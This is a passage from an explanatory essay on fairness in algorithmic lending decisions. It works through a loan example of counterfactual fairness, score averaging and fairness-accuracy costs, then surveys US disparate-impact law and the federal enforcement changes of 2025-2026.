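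Dropping a proxy can also backfire when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) models a decision maker who has biased beliefs and receives an algorithm's predictions. In this setting, excluding close proxies may hurt efforts to reduce disparities if it makes the predictions less informative about true differences between groups. A loan officer who wrongly believes that group 0 rarely repays could keep believing it if every applicant had the same score.

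### Adding religion

Each score now equals the repayment rate for that combination of religion and app use, so the group averages are equal:

Group 1: 0.62 × 0.765 + 0.38 × 0.595 = 0.70

Group 0: 0.38 × 0.805 + 0.62 × 0.635 = 0.70

This fits the stricter criterion of Ashurst and colleagues, which rules out an incentive for a positive ITV when the protected attribute is an input. In their music example, adding gender reduces ITV from 0.04 to zero. It raises the score of women who failed the biased initial test but lowers the score of women who passed it from 0.905 to 0.903. Ashurst and colleagues accept that talented women who passed may consider this unfair. The lender's app users in group 1 have a similar complaint. Their score falls from 0.78 to 0.765 because of who else in their religion uses the app.

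The lender's scores are also no longer counterfactually fair. An applicant in group 0 without the app scores 0.635 but would score 0.595 in group 1. With a cut-off of 0.70, this difference doesn't change anyone's loan decision, so the decisions remain counterfactually fair. If the lender used the scores to set interest rates, religion would affect what people pay.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested the opposite step, removing the protected attribute, in four policy settings. Removal made models somewhat fairer in education crowdfunding and student outcomes, had no effect in housing safety, and made models somewhat less fair on average in inmate mental health. There is no theoretical reason to expect the same result in every setting, since a model that uses the attribute still reproduces any gap in the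 recorded outcomes.

### Averaging over religion

To restore counterfactual fairness, the lender can score each applicant under both religions and take the average:

Ŷ = P(A = 1)·f(W, 1) + P(A = 0)·f(W, 0)

Here f(W, a) is the score of the model that uses religion. The groups are equally large, so app users score (0.765 + 0.805)/2 = 0.785 and other people 0.615. An applicant's religion no longer matters, but the score gap returns:

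0.24 × (0.785 − 0.615) = 0.041

That gap is slightly larger than the original model's 0.038, and the predictions are very slightly less accurate. The original score of 0.78 was also an average of 0.765 and 0.805, but with weights that matched the actual mix of app users, 62% from group 1 and 38% from group 0. Equal weights do not reflect that mix. The lender would have done better not to ask about religion.

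Anthis and Veitch prove that this average is counterfactually fair if, once A is known, the inputs carry information about Y only through the part that A does not affect. The loan example meets that condition. But averaging does not change the link that region creates between religion and the app.

In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) also average, but when they change A they recompute every input that A affects. They prove that this gives the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor if A is independent of the background factors and if A and the inputs together determine those factors exactly. The loan example meets neither condition, which is why the app-only model can be more accurate than the average.

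The choice between the two recipes matters when A affects the inputs. In the red-car example, an insurer that used both race and car colour predicted W − 2A, which equals the driver's aggressiveness U and is counterfactually fair. Switching race while leaving the car unchanged gives the average

½ [W + (W − 2)] = W − 1

Changing a driver's race now changes the prediction by 2, and the average predictions for the two races also differ by 2, so the simple average has made a fair model unfair. The condition in Anthis and Veitch's theorem excludes this case. Under Zhou and colleagues' method, the car's colour changes along with race, and both predictions and their average equal U.

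Zhou and colleagues also calculate the price of counterfactual fairness under their assumptions. For squared error, the best fair predictor has an extra loss of

Var(A) × E[(E(Y | U, A = 1) − E(Y | U, A = 0))²]

where U now stands for all the background factors. If membership of group 1 raised everyone's chance of repaying by 10 points, and the groups were equally large, the extra loss would be 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. If A made no difference to people with the same background factors, counterfactual fairness would cost nothing.

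### CAFP

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) turns the simpler average into a wrapper for existing classifiers. The wrapper queries the classifier twice for each person, once with each value of A, and gives the two scores equal weight. It needs no retraining and no record of the person's actual group, but the classifier must accept A as an input.

They tested it with three types of model on the Adult income data (where A was sex), COMPAS (race) and a German credit dataset (age). The gap in the rate of positive predictions shrank in all nine cases, by between 5% and 53%, and accuracy changed by at most about 0.6 percentage points. Results for two of the model types, with gaps in percentage points, were:

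| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, logistic regression | 18.7 | 11.6 | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Adult, random forest | 19.3 | 18.4 | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 23.6 | 16.3 | 66.6% | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, random forest | 18.3 | 13.4 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 10.7 | 5.1 | 74.2% | 73.8% |
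| German credit, random forest | 6.0 | 4.3 | 75.5% | 75.4% |

Averaging preserves accuracy partly because it changes little. An older method, which switches decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group, reduced the gap of the COMPAS logistic regression to 2.2 points, with an accuracy of 65.4%. It reduced the gap far more than averaging did but lost about one more point of accuracy, and its results varied more between runs.

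Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging achieves demographic parity when the other inputs are independent of A. In that case, any model that ignores A also achieves it.

Another of Arévalo and Oliva's theorems is wrong. It limits the equalised-odds gap after averaging to half the average change in the original score when A is switched. In the loan example, switching religion changes every score by 0.041, so the limit would be 0.020. But among people who would repay, app use differs by 24 percentage points between the groups, so the averaged scores differ by 0.24 × 0.170 = 0.041. The mistake is clearer in the app-only model, where switching religion has no effect. The limit would be zero, yet the gap is 0.038. The proof does not account for the groups having different inputs. Arévalo and Oliva suggest that practitioners use the limit to certify fairness, but an auditor who did so would wrongly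 certify this lender.

### Adding region

A lender that records region can judge the app in context. In region 1, 90% of careful people and 50% of the others have the app, so 64.3% of app users are careful and their score is 0.757. In region 0, where the app is rarer, 83.3% of its users are careful and they score 0.833. The average within each region is 0.70:

Region 1: 0.7 × 0.757 + 0.3 × 0.567 = 0.70

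Region 0: 0.3 × 0.833 + 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.70

The religions therefore also have equal average scores, no matter how their members are spread across the regions. Religion adds no information once the lender knows region and app use, so the stricter criterion of Ashurst and colleagues does not flag this model either. Since religion affects neither input, the scores remain counterfactually fair. The squared error is 0.2024, lower than the 0.2032 achieved by adding religion instead.

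This holds only while region is unprotected. An app user from region 0 who scores 0.833 would score 0.757 if they had come from region 1, so a lender that had to protect region because it is a cause of religion would fail the test.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the accuracy lost under a fairness constraint among the causal paths, and finds fairness and utility "almost always in tension" on real datasets. Under its approach, dropping the app to remove the spurious path raises the lender's error by 0.0064. Recording region instead removes the same score gap and lowers the error by 0.0012. The tension comes from restricting a fixed set of inputs, so a lender that can collect a better input may avoid it.

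### The 24 points that remain

Adding religion, averaging, and adding region each leave every app user above 0.70 and everyone else below it, so approvals stay the same. The derivative-based tuning method from the previous section would not help either, because it targets only gaps that A causes.

At another cut-off, a correction can make the approval gap worse. Suppose the lender required a repayment rate of 0.77. The original model would still approve all app users. The model that uses religion would approve app users in group 0, who score 0.805, and nobody in group 1. Its average scores are equal across the two groups, but the approval gap has reversed to 38 percentage points in favour of group 0.

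If a lottery approved each person with a probability equal to their score, the approval gap would be zero with religion or region as an input, and 4.1 points with averaging. But profit per applicant would still be only 0.068 with religion and 0.076 with region. Ashurst and colleagues note that no lottery is needed when the output is an amount, such as an insurance payout.

A lender that knows region can use chance more sparingly. It could approve half the applicants in each region:

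- in region 1, five-sevenths of app users, chosen at random
- in region 0, all app users and two-sevenths of the others, chosen at random

Both religions then have an approval rate of 50%, and profit is 0.29 per applicant. The rule depends only on region, app use and chance, so it is counterfactually fair. With these symmetrical numbers it also satisfies equalised odds. Equalising approvals by religion directly would give a higher profit, 0.32 per applicant, but an applicant's religion would then affect their chance of a loan.

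The accuracy lost to such a correction varies widely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted the decisions of trained models in eight evaluations. In one, the adjustment reduced the gap in positive decisions by 96 to 97% for three models, while accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for a random forest. On COMPAS, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points. These figures also include the effect of changing what the decisions were meant to optimise, so they overstate or understate the accuracy lost to fairness alone by an unknown amount.

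### What counterfactual fairness costs a decision maker

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved much harsher results about cost. Their example is a college with a limited number of places that knows each applicant's race and test score. Its decision makers value an applicant with inputs x at

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ·(1 if from the target racial group, otherwise 0)

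They may disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, as long as it is not negative. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they all prefer another policy that respects the limit on places.

Their Theorem 1 shows that for almost every distribution of inputs and counterfactual inputs, in a precise mathematical sense, every counterfactually fair decision policy is strongly Pareto dominated. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best such policy was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

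The lottery follows from Theorem 2. Counterfactual fairness requires the highest admission chance of any applicant to equal the average chance over all the test scores that applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. If the applicant might have had any score, everyone in the other group must therefore have the maximum chance. The same argument, starting from an applicant in that group, shows that everyone in the first group must have it too, so the college cannot use test scores.

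Under the theorem's conditions, decisions can depend only on inputs that A does not affect. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if the college also recorded age, and race had no causal connection to age, a counterfactually fair policy would admit students by age alone. Non-causal covariates can therefore remain in use. If religion affected income, and every income was possible under either religion, a lender would have to ignore income but could keep using the payment app.

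The theorem has exceptions. If race shifted every test score by the same constant, as in the invented test on which examiners deduct ten points from one group, a college could set cut-offs that differ by that constant. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

With a cut-off of 0.70, counterfactual fairness costs the lender nothing, since knowing religion would not change whom it approves. A shortage of funds changes this. Suppose it can lend to only 30% of applicants:

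| Rule | Group 1 approved | Group 0 approved | Profit per applicant | Counterfactually fair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice among app users | 37.2% | 22.8% | 0.24 | Yes |
| App users in group 0 first, then group 1 | 22.0% | 38.0% | 0.27 | No |
| App users in region 0 first, then region 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0.29 | Yes |

If the lender knows only religion and app use, the first rule is the best counterfactually fair one. The second rule earns more than the first and gives more loans to group 0. But the third is also better than the first on both counts, and it is still counterfactually fair. How much the constraint reduces earnings and loans to group 0 therefore depends on which non-descendants of A the lender has recorded.

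Anthis and Veitch challenge the idea that fairness must reduce accuracy. They prove that if selection is the only reason for the association between A and Y, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the selected data is also the most accurate predictor of any kind in the population without selection. When selection depends on the outcome, the overall outcome rate must also be the same in the selected data and the population. They tested this kind of selection on the Adult data, where the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one in the selected data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate in the unbiased population (86.6% against 85.7%). These results concern the accuracy of predictions, not the best use of a limited budget, so they do not answer the question about college places.

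Silva's broader defence is that a prediction is not yet a decision. A college can make counterfactually fair predictions and then apply other goals, such as a minimum intake of students from a particular background. A lender could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme risks and rank the remaining applicants by counterfactually fair scores. This avoids much of the loss, but the final decisions need not be counterfactually fair, and Nilforoshan and colleagues analysed decisions rather than predictions. Silva also argues that society could share the cost of failed loans, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, so that lenders have less reason to refuse disadvantaged applicants.

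*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) responds to the same restriction by treating fairness as a property of the decision maker's utility function instead of the policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues also turn to the utility function, where they would include goals such as diversity. They would then choose the policy with the best expected consequences, without a causal fairness constraint. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of what each decision would cause and a way to find out how people weigh the results.

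## Limits that discrimination law sets

The lender in the loan example profits from a rule that approves 62% of applicants from one religion and 38% from the other, so it has no commercial reason to close the gap, but discrimination law may give it a legal one. US law recognises disparate-treatment claims, in which the plaintiff must show that the defendant had a discriminatory motive, and disparate-impact claims, in which the plaintiff challenges a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group and has no adequate justification.

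Counterfactual fairness resembles the ban on disparate treatment, but a model can satisfy one and violate the other. If the lender had chosen the payment app to keep out group 0, its rule would still be counterfactually fair, but the motive would make the choice disparate treatment. Even opponents of disparate-impact claims accept that a neutral rule can hide such a motive. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* points out that judges have decades of experience detecting pretexts. Conversely, the insurer that priced by car colour violated counterfactual fairness without any discriminatory motive.

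The lender in the loan example has no such motive either, so a case against it would have to rest on disparate impact.

### The three steps of an impact case

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

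Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch, describes how a case now proceeds:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
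3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The words "equally effective" are the office's own addition, in brackets, to its quotation from the statute.

The first step requires more than unequal numbers. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that they also had to identify the hiring practice that caused the imbalance.

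A plaintiff suing the lender could do this easily, because the lender has only one rule. The Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to rule out external causes, and the lender might argue that it did not create the regional difference in app use. But that difference would not affect anyone's loan if the lender ignored the app.

### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain a rule of thumb for judging differences in hiring. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

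For the lender, the ratio is 38/62 = 0.61, below the threshold of 0.8. If the lender still approved 62% of group 1, it would have to approve at least 49.6% of group 0 to reach the threshold. This is only an illustration, since the rule was written for employment, not credit, and for race, sex and ethnic groups, not religion.

The rule uses the ratio of approval rates, not the difference between them, so rates of 100% and 80% pass, while rates of 2% and 1% fail. The lender's average scores have a ratio of 0.95, so they would also pass.

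The FTC calls both the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test "suspect". Fisher's test estimates how likely chance alone is to produce a difference between groups.

### Can a variable be necessary if it only predicts?

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court asked whether the requirements were related to job performance, not whether they caused it. The 1978 Guidelines are more specific. They describe three ways for an employer to validate a selection procedure, and none requires a causal effect:

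- Criterion-related validity: data show that the procedure is "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important work behaviour.
- Construct validity: data show that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for the job.
- Content validity: data show that the procedure is representative of important parts of the job.

If similar standards applied to lending, use of the payment app would have a good chance of meeting the first. Its correlation with repayment is 0.17, which would normally be statistically significant in a sample of a few hundred borrowers. It might also meet the second as a measure of carefulness, although a plaintiff could point out that it measures this differently in the two regions. It would fail the third, because using an app is not a sample of repaying a loan.

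The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who reads the Guidelines as requiring a correlation to be both significant and strong enough to justify the impact. There is no obvious way to decide whether a correlation of 0.17 justifies a gap of 24 points.

The office itself argues for a much weaker test, under which an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that selection procedures are job related and hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. The app would pass this test easily, because it turns a lending business that breaks even into a profitable one.

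Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2021 to 2025, defends a stricter standard in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She asks whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Her example is a trucking company that rejected women because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

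But Burrows also objects to tools that nobody can show to "predict job performance", which suggests that good evidence of prediction might satisfy her. She and the Office of Legal Counsel mainly disagree about whether an employer must produce that evidence or can rely on a presumption. Under either view, an employer might be able to use a covariate that does not cause job performance.

Some scholars look instead at why a variable predicts. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank that predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they have. Marital status is a protected attribute in US credit law. When a statistician adds it to the model, the two inputs lose all their predictive power, because they predicted default only by indicating who was divorced. Fagan calls them proxies for marital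 status.

The payment app is not a proxy in this sense, because it predicts repayment slightly better once the lender knows an applicant's religion. The difference in repayment between app users and other people is 17 points within each religion and 16 points overall. A test for variables that predict by revealing the protected attribute would therefore not flag the app, despite the 24-point gap.

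Fagan's general rule is that a developer should remove a proxy if the model remains just as accurate without it. Where accuracy would fall, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on a model's proxy power. Fagan reasons that small differences in accuracy probably reflect differences in measurement technique, so a simple cap would cost less than arguing over them in court. The general rule would not help group 0 unless the lender could replace the app with something better, because removing the app would eliminate the lender's entire profit.

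### Searching for an alternative

In the third step of an impact case, the plaintiff may propose such a replacement. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies one place to look for it, the Rashomon set, which contains the models whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best possible model's. These models predict the outcome about equally well but often produce different gaps.

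In one analysis, every way of assigning yes-or-no predictions to N people counts as a separate model, which gives 2ᴺ possible models. A model drawn at random from the Rashomon set, the models with nearly the best accuracy, is much less fair than the model in that set with the smallest gap between groups. A company that considers only accuracy is therefore unlikely to find the fairest model by luck.

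A larger tolerance allows many more models and so more chances of finding one with a small gap. But Dai and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a small enough ε, the average model in the set loses as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. A company that accepts a loss of up to one percentage point should therefore expect to lose the full point.

These results show which models are possible in principle, but a company may not be able to find them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training might never produce some of these models. They also cite Laufer and others, who showed that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general and that a reduction in the gap may not carry over to new data.

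Searching among models would achieve nothing for the lender. If it decides only by whether applicants use the app, and does not randomise, it has four possible rules: approve everyone, approve no one, approve only app users, or approve only non-users. The third is the only profitable rule.

Searching for a better input is more promising. Suppose the lender could obtain payment records that correctly classify 80% of applicants as careful or careless, whatever their region, religion or app use. It would then approve everyone recorded as careful, which is 50% of each religion. Of these borrowers, 82% would repay, so the profit per applicant would be

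0.5 × (0.82 × 3 − 0.18 × 7) = 0.60

The app earns 0.40, and records that were right for just over 70% of applicants would still earn more. The lender could even keep the app in its model, because with a cut-off of 0.70 the app would no longer change anyone's decision.

However, if the 80% records cost more than 0.20 per applicant, the lender could argue that they are not equally effective, because under *Wards Cove* the comparison between practices includes "the cost or other burdens". The Office of Legal Counsel would make it even harder for plaintiffs, who it thinks should lose whenever the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable. On that view, a model from the Rashomon set might not count as an equally effective alternative if it is even slightly less accurate than the company's own.

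It is also unclear who should search for alternative models. Fagan would leave this to plaintiffs, provided that they can get data for testing, because a defendant has little incentive to carry out a costly search. Dai and colleagues support a proposal by Black and others that companies should search before they deploy a model. The proposal relies on there being many equally accurate models. If one of them has a smaller gap than the company's model, the company cannot claim that accuracy required the larger gap.

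A company that searches may instead risk liability for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

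The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral practice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If that is right, choosing a model because it has a smaller racial gap could be unlawful. Yet the third step of the disparate-impact test makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The office accepts that step but does not explain how an employer could look for such an alternative without considering race.

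This risk depends on which correction the lender makes. Adding religion to the model would be the riskiest, because federal credit law prohibits discrimination by religion. The search that Dai and colleagues describe has a similar problem, since their models may use the protected attribute as an input. Buying payment records would be much easier to defend, because the lender would have good reason to buy them even if it had never measured the gap.

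### What agencies enforce and what statutes provide

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give such claims low priority. The order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", argues that the threat of liability pushes businesses to consider race and balance their numbers by race. Burrows replies that the law protects every group equally and forbids only unjustified impacts.

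In employment, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan in June 2026 that follows the order, K-12 Dive reported. Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional. The Guidelines remained in effect, but by October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That month the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants' criminal records, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

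The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to remove the "effects test", the regulation's version of disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. On 7 August, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind, though it would still pursue intentional discrimination in credit. It also agreed to relax some obligations it had imposed on car dealers in earlier settlements.

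None of these steps repeals a statute, and the statutes differ in how clearly they cover disparate impact:

| Field | Basis for an impact claim | Federal enforcement in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | Title VII covers disparate impact expressly | The EEOC's plan is to stop pursuing impact claims |
| Housing | The Supreme Court read the Fair Housing Act as covering it in 2015 | The housing department has also moved away from impact claims |
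| Credit | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention it, but some courts have allowed such claims | The CFPB and the FTC reject impact claims |

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. Workers can therefore still sue employers under Title VII. Judges may find the opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

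An applicant who sued the lender in the loan example would have a weaker position, because the court would first have to decide whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. In a 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court set out a test for this that depends on the statute's wording. The FTC argues that the courts that allowed disparate-impact claims under the credit statute never applied that test.

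State law may offer another way to challenge unjustified impacts. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that state and federal protections against such impacts remain enforceable, and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress.

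The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, the same conflict that arose in *Ricci*.

The CFPB's rule also faces challenges in court. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the second suit to overturn it, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A victory for the plaintiffs could restore the effects test to Regulation B, but it would not by itself make the CFPB or the FTC bring cases under that test.
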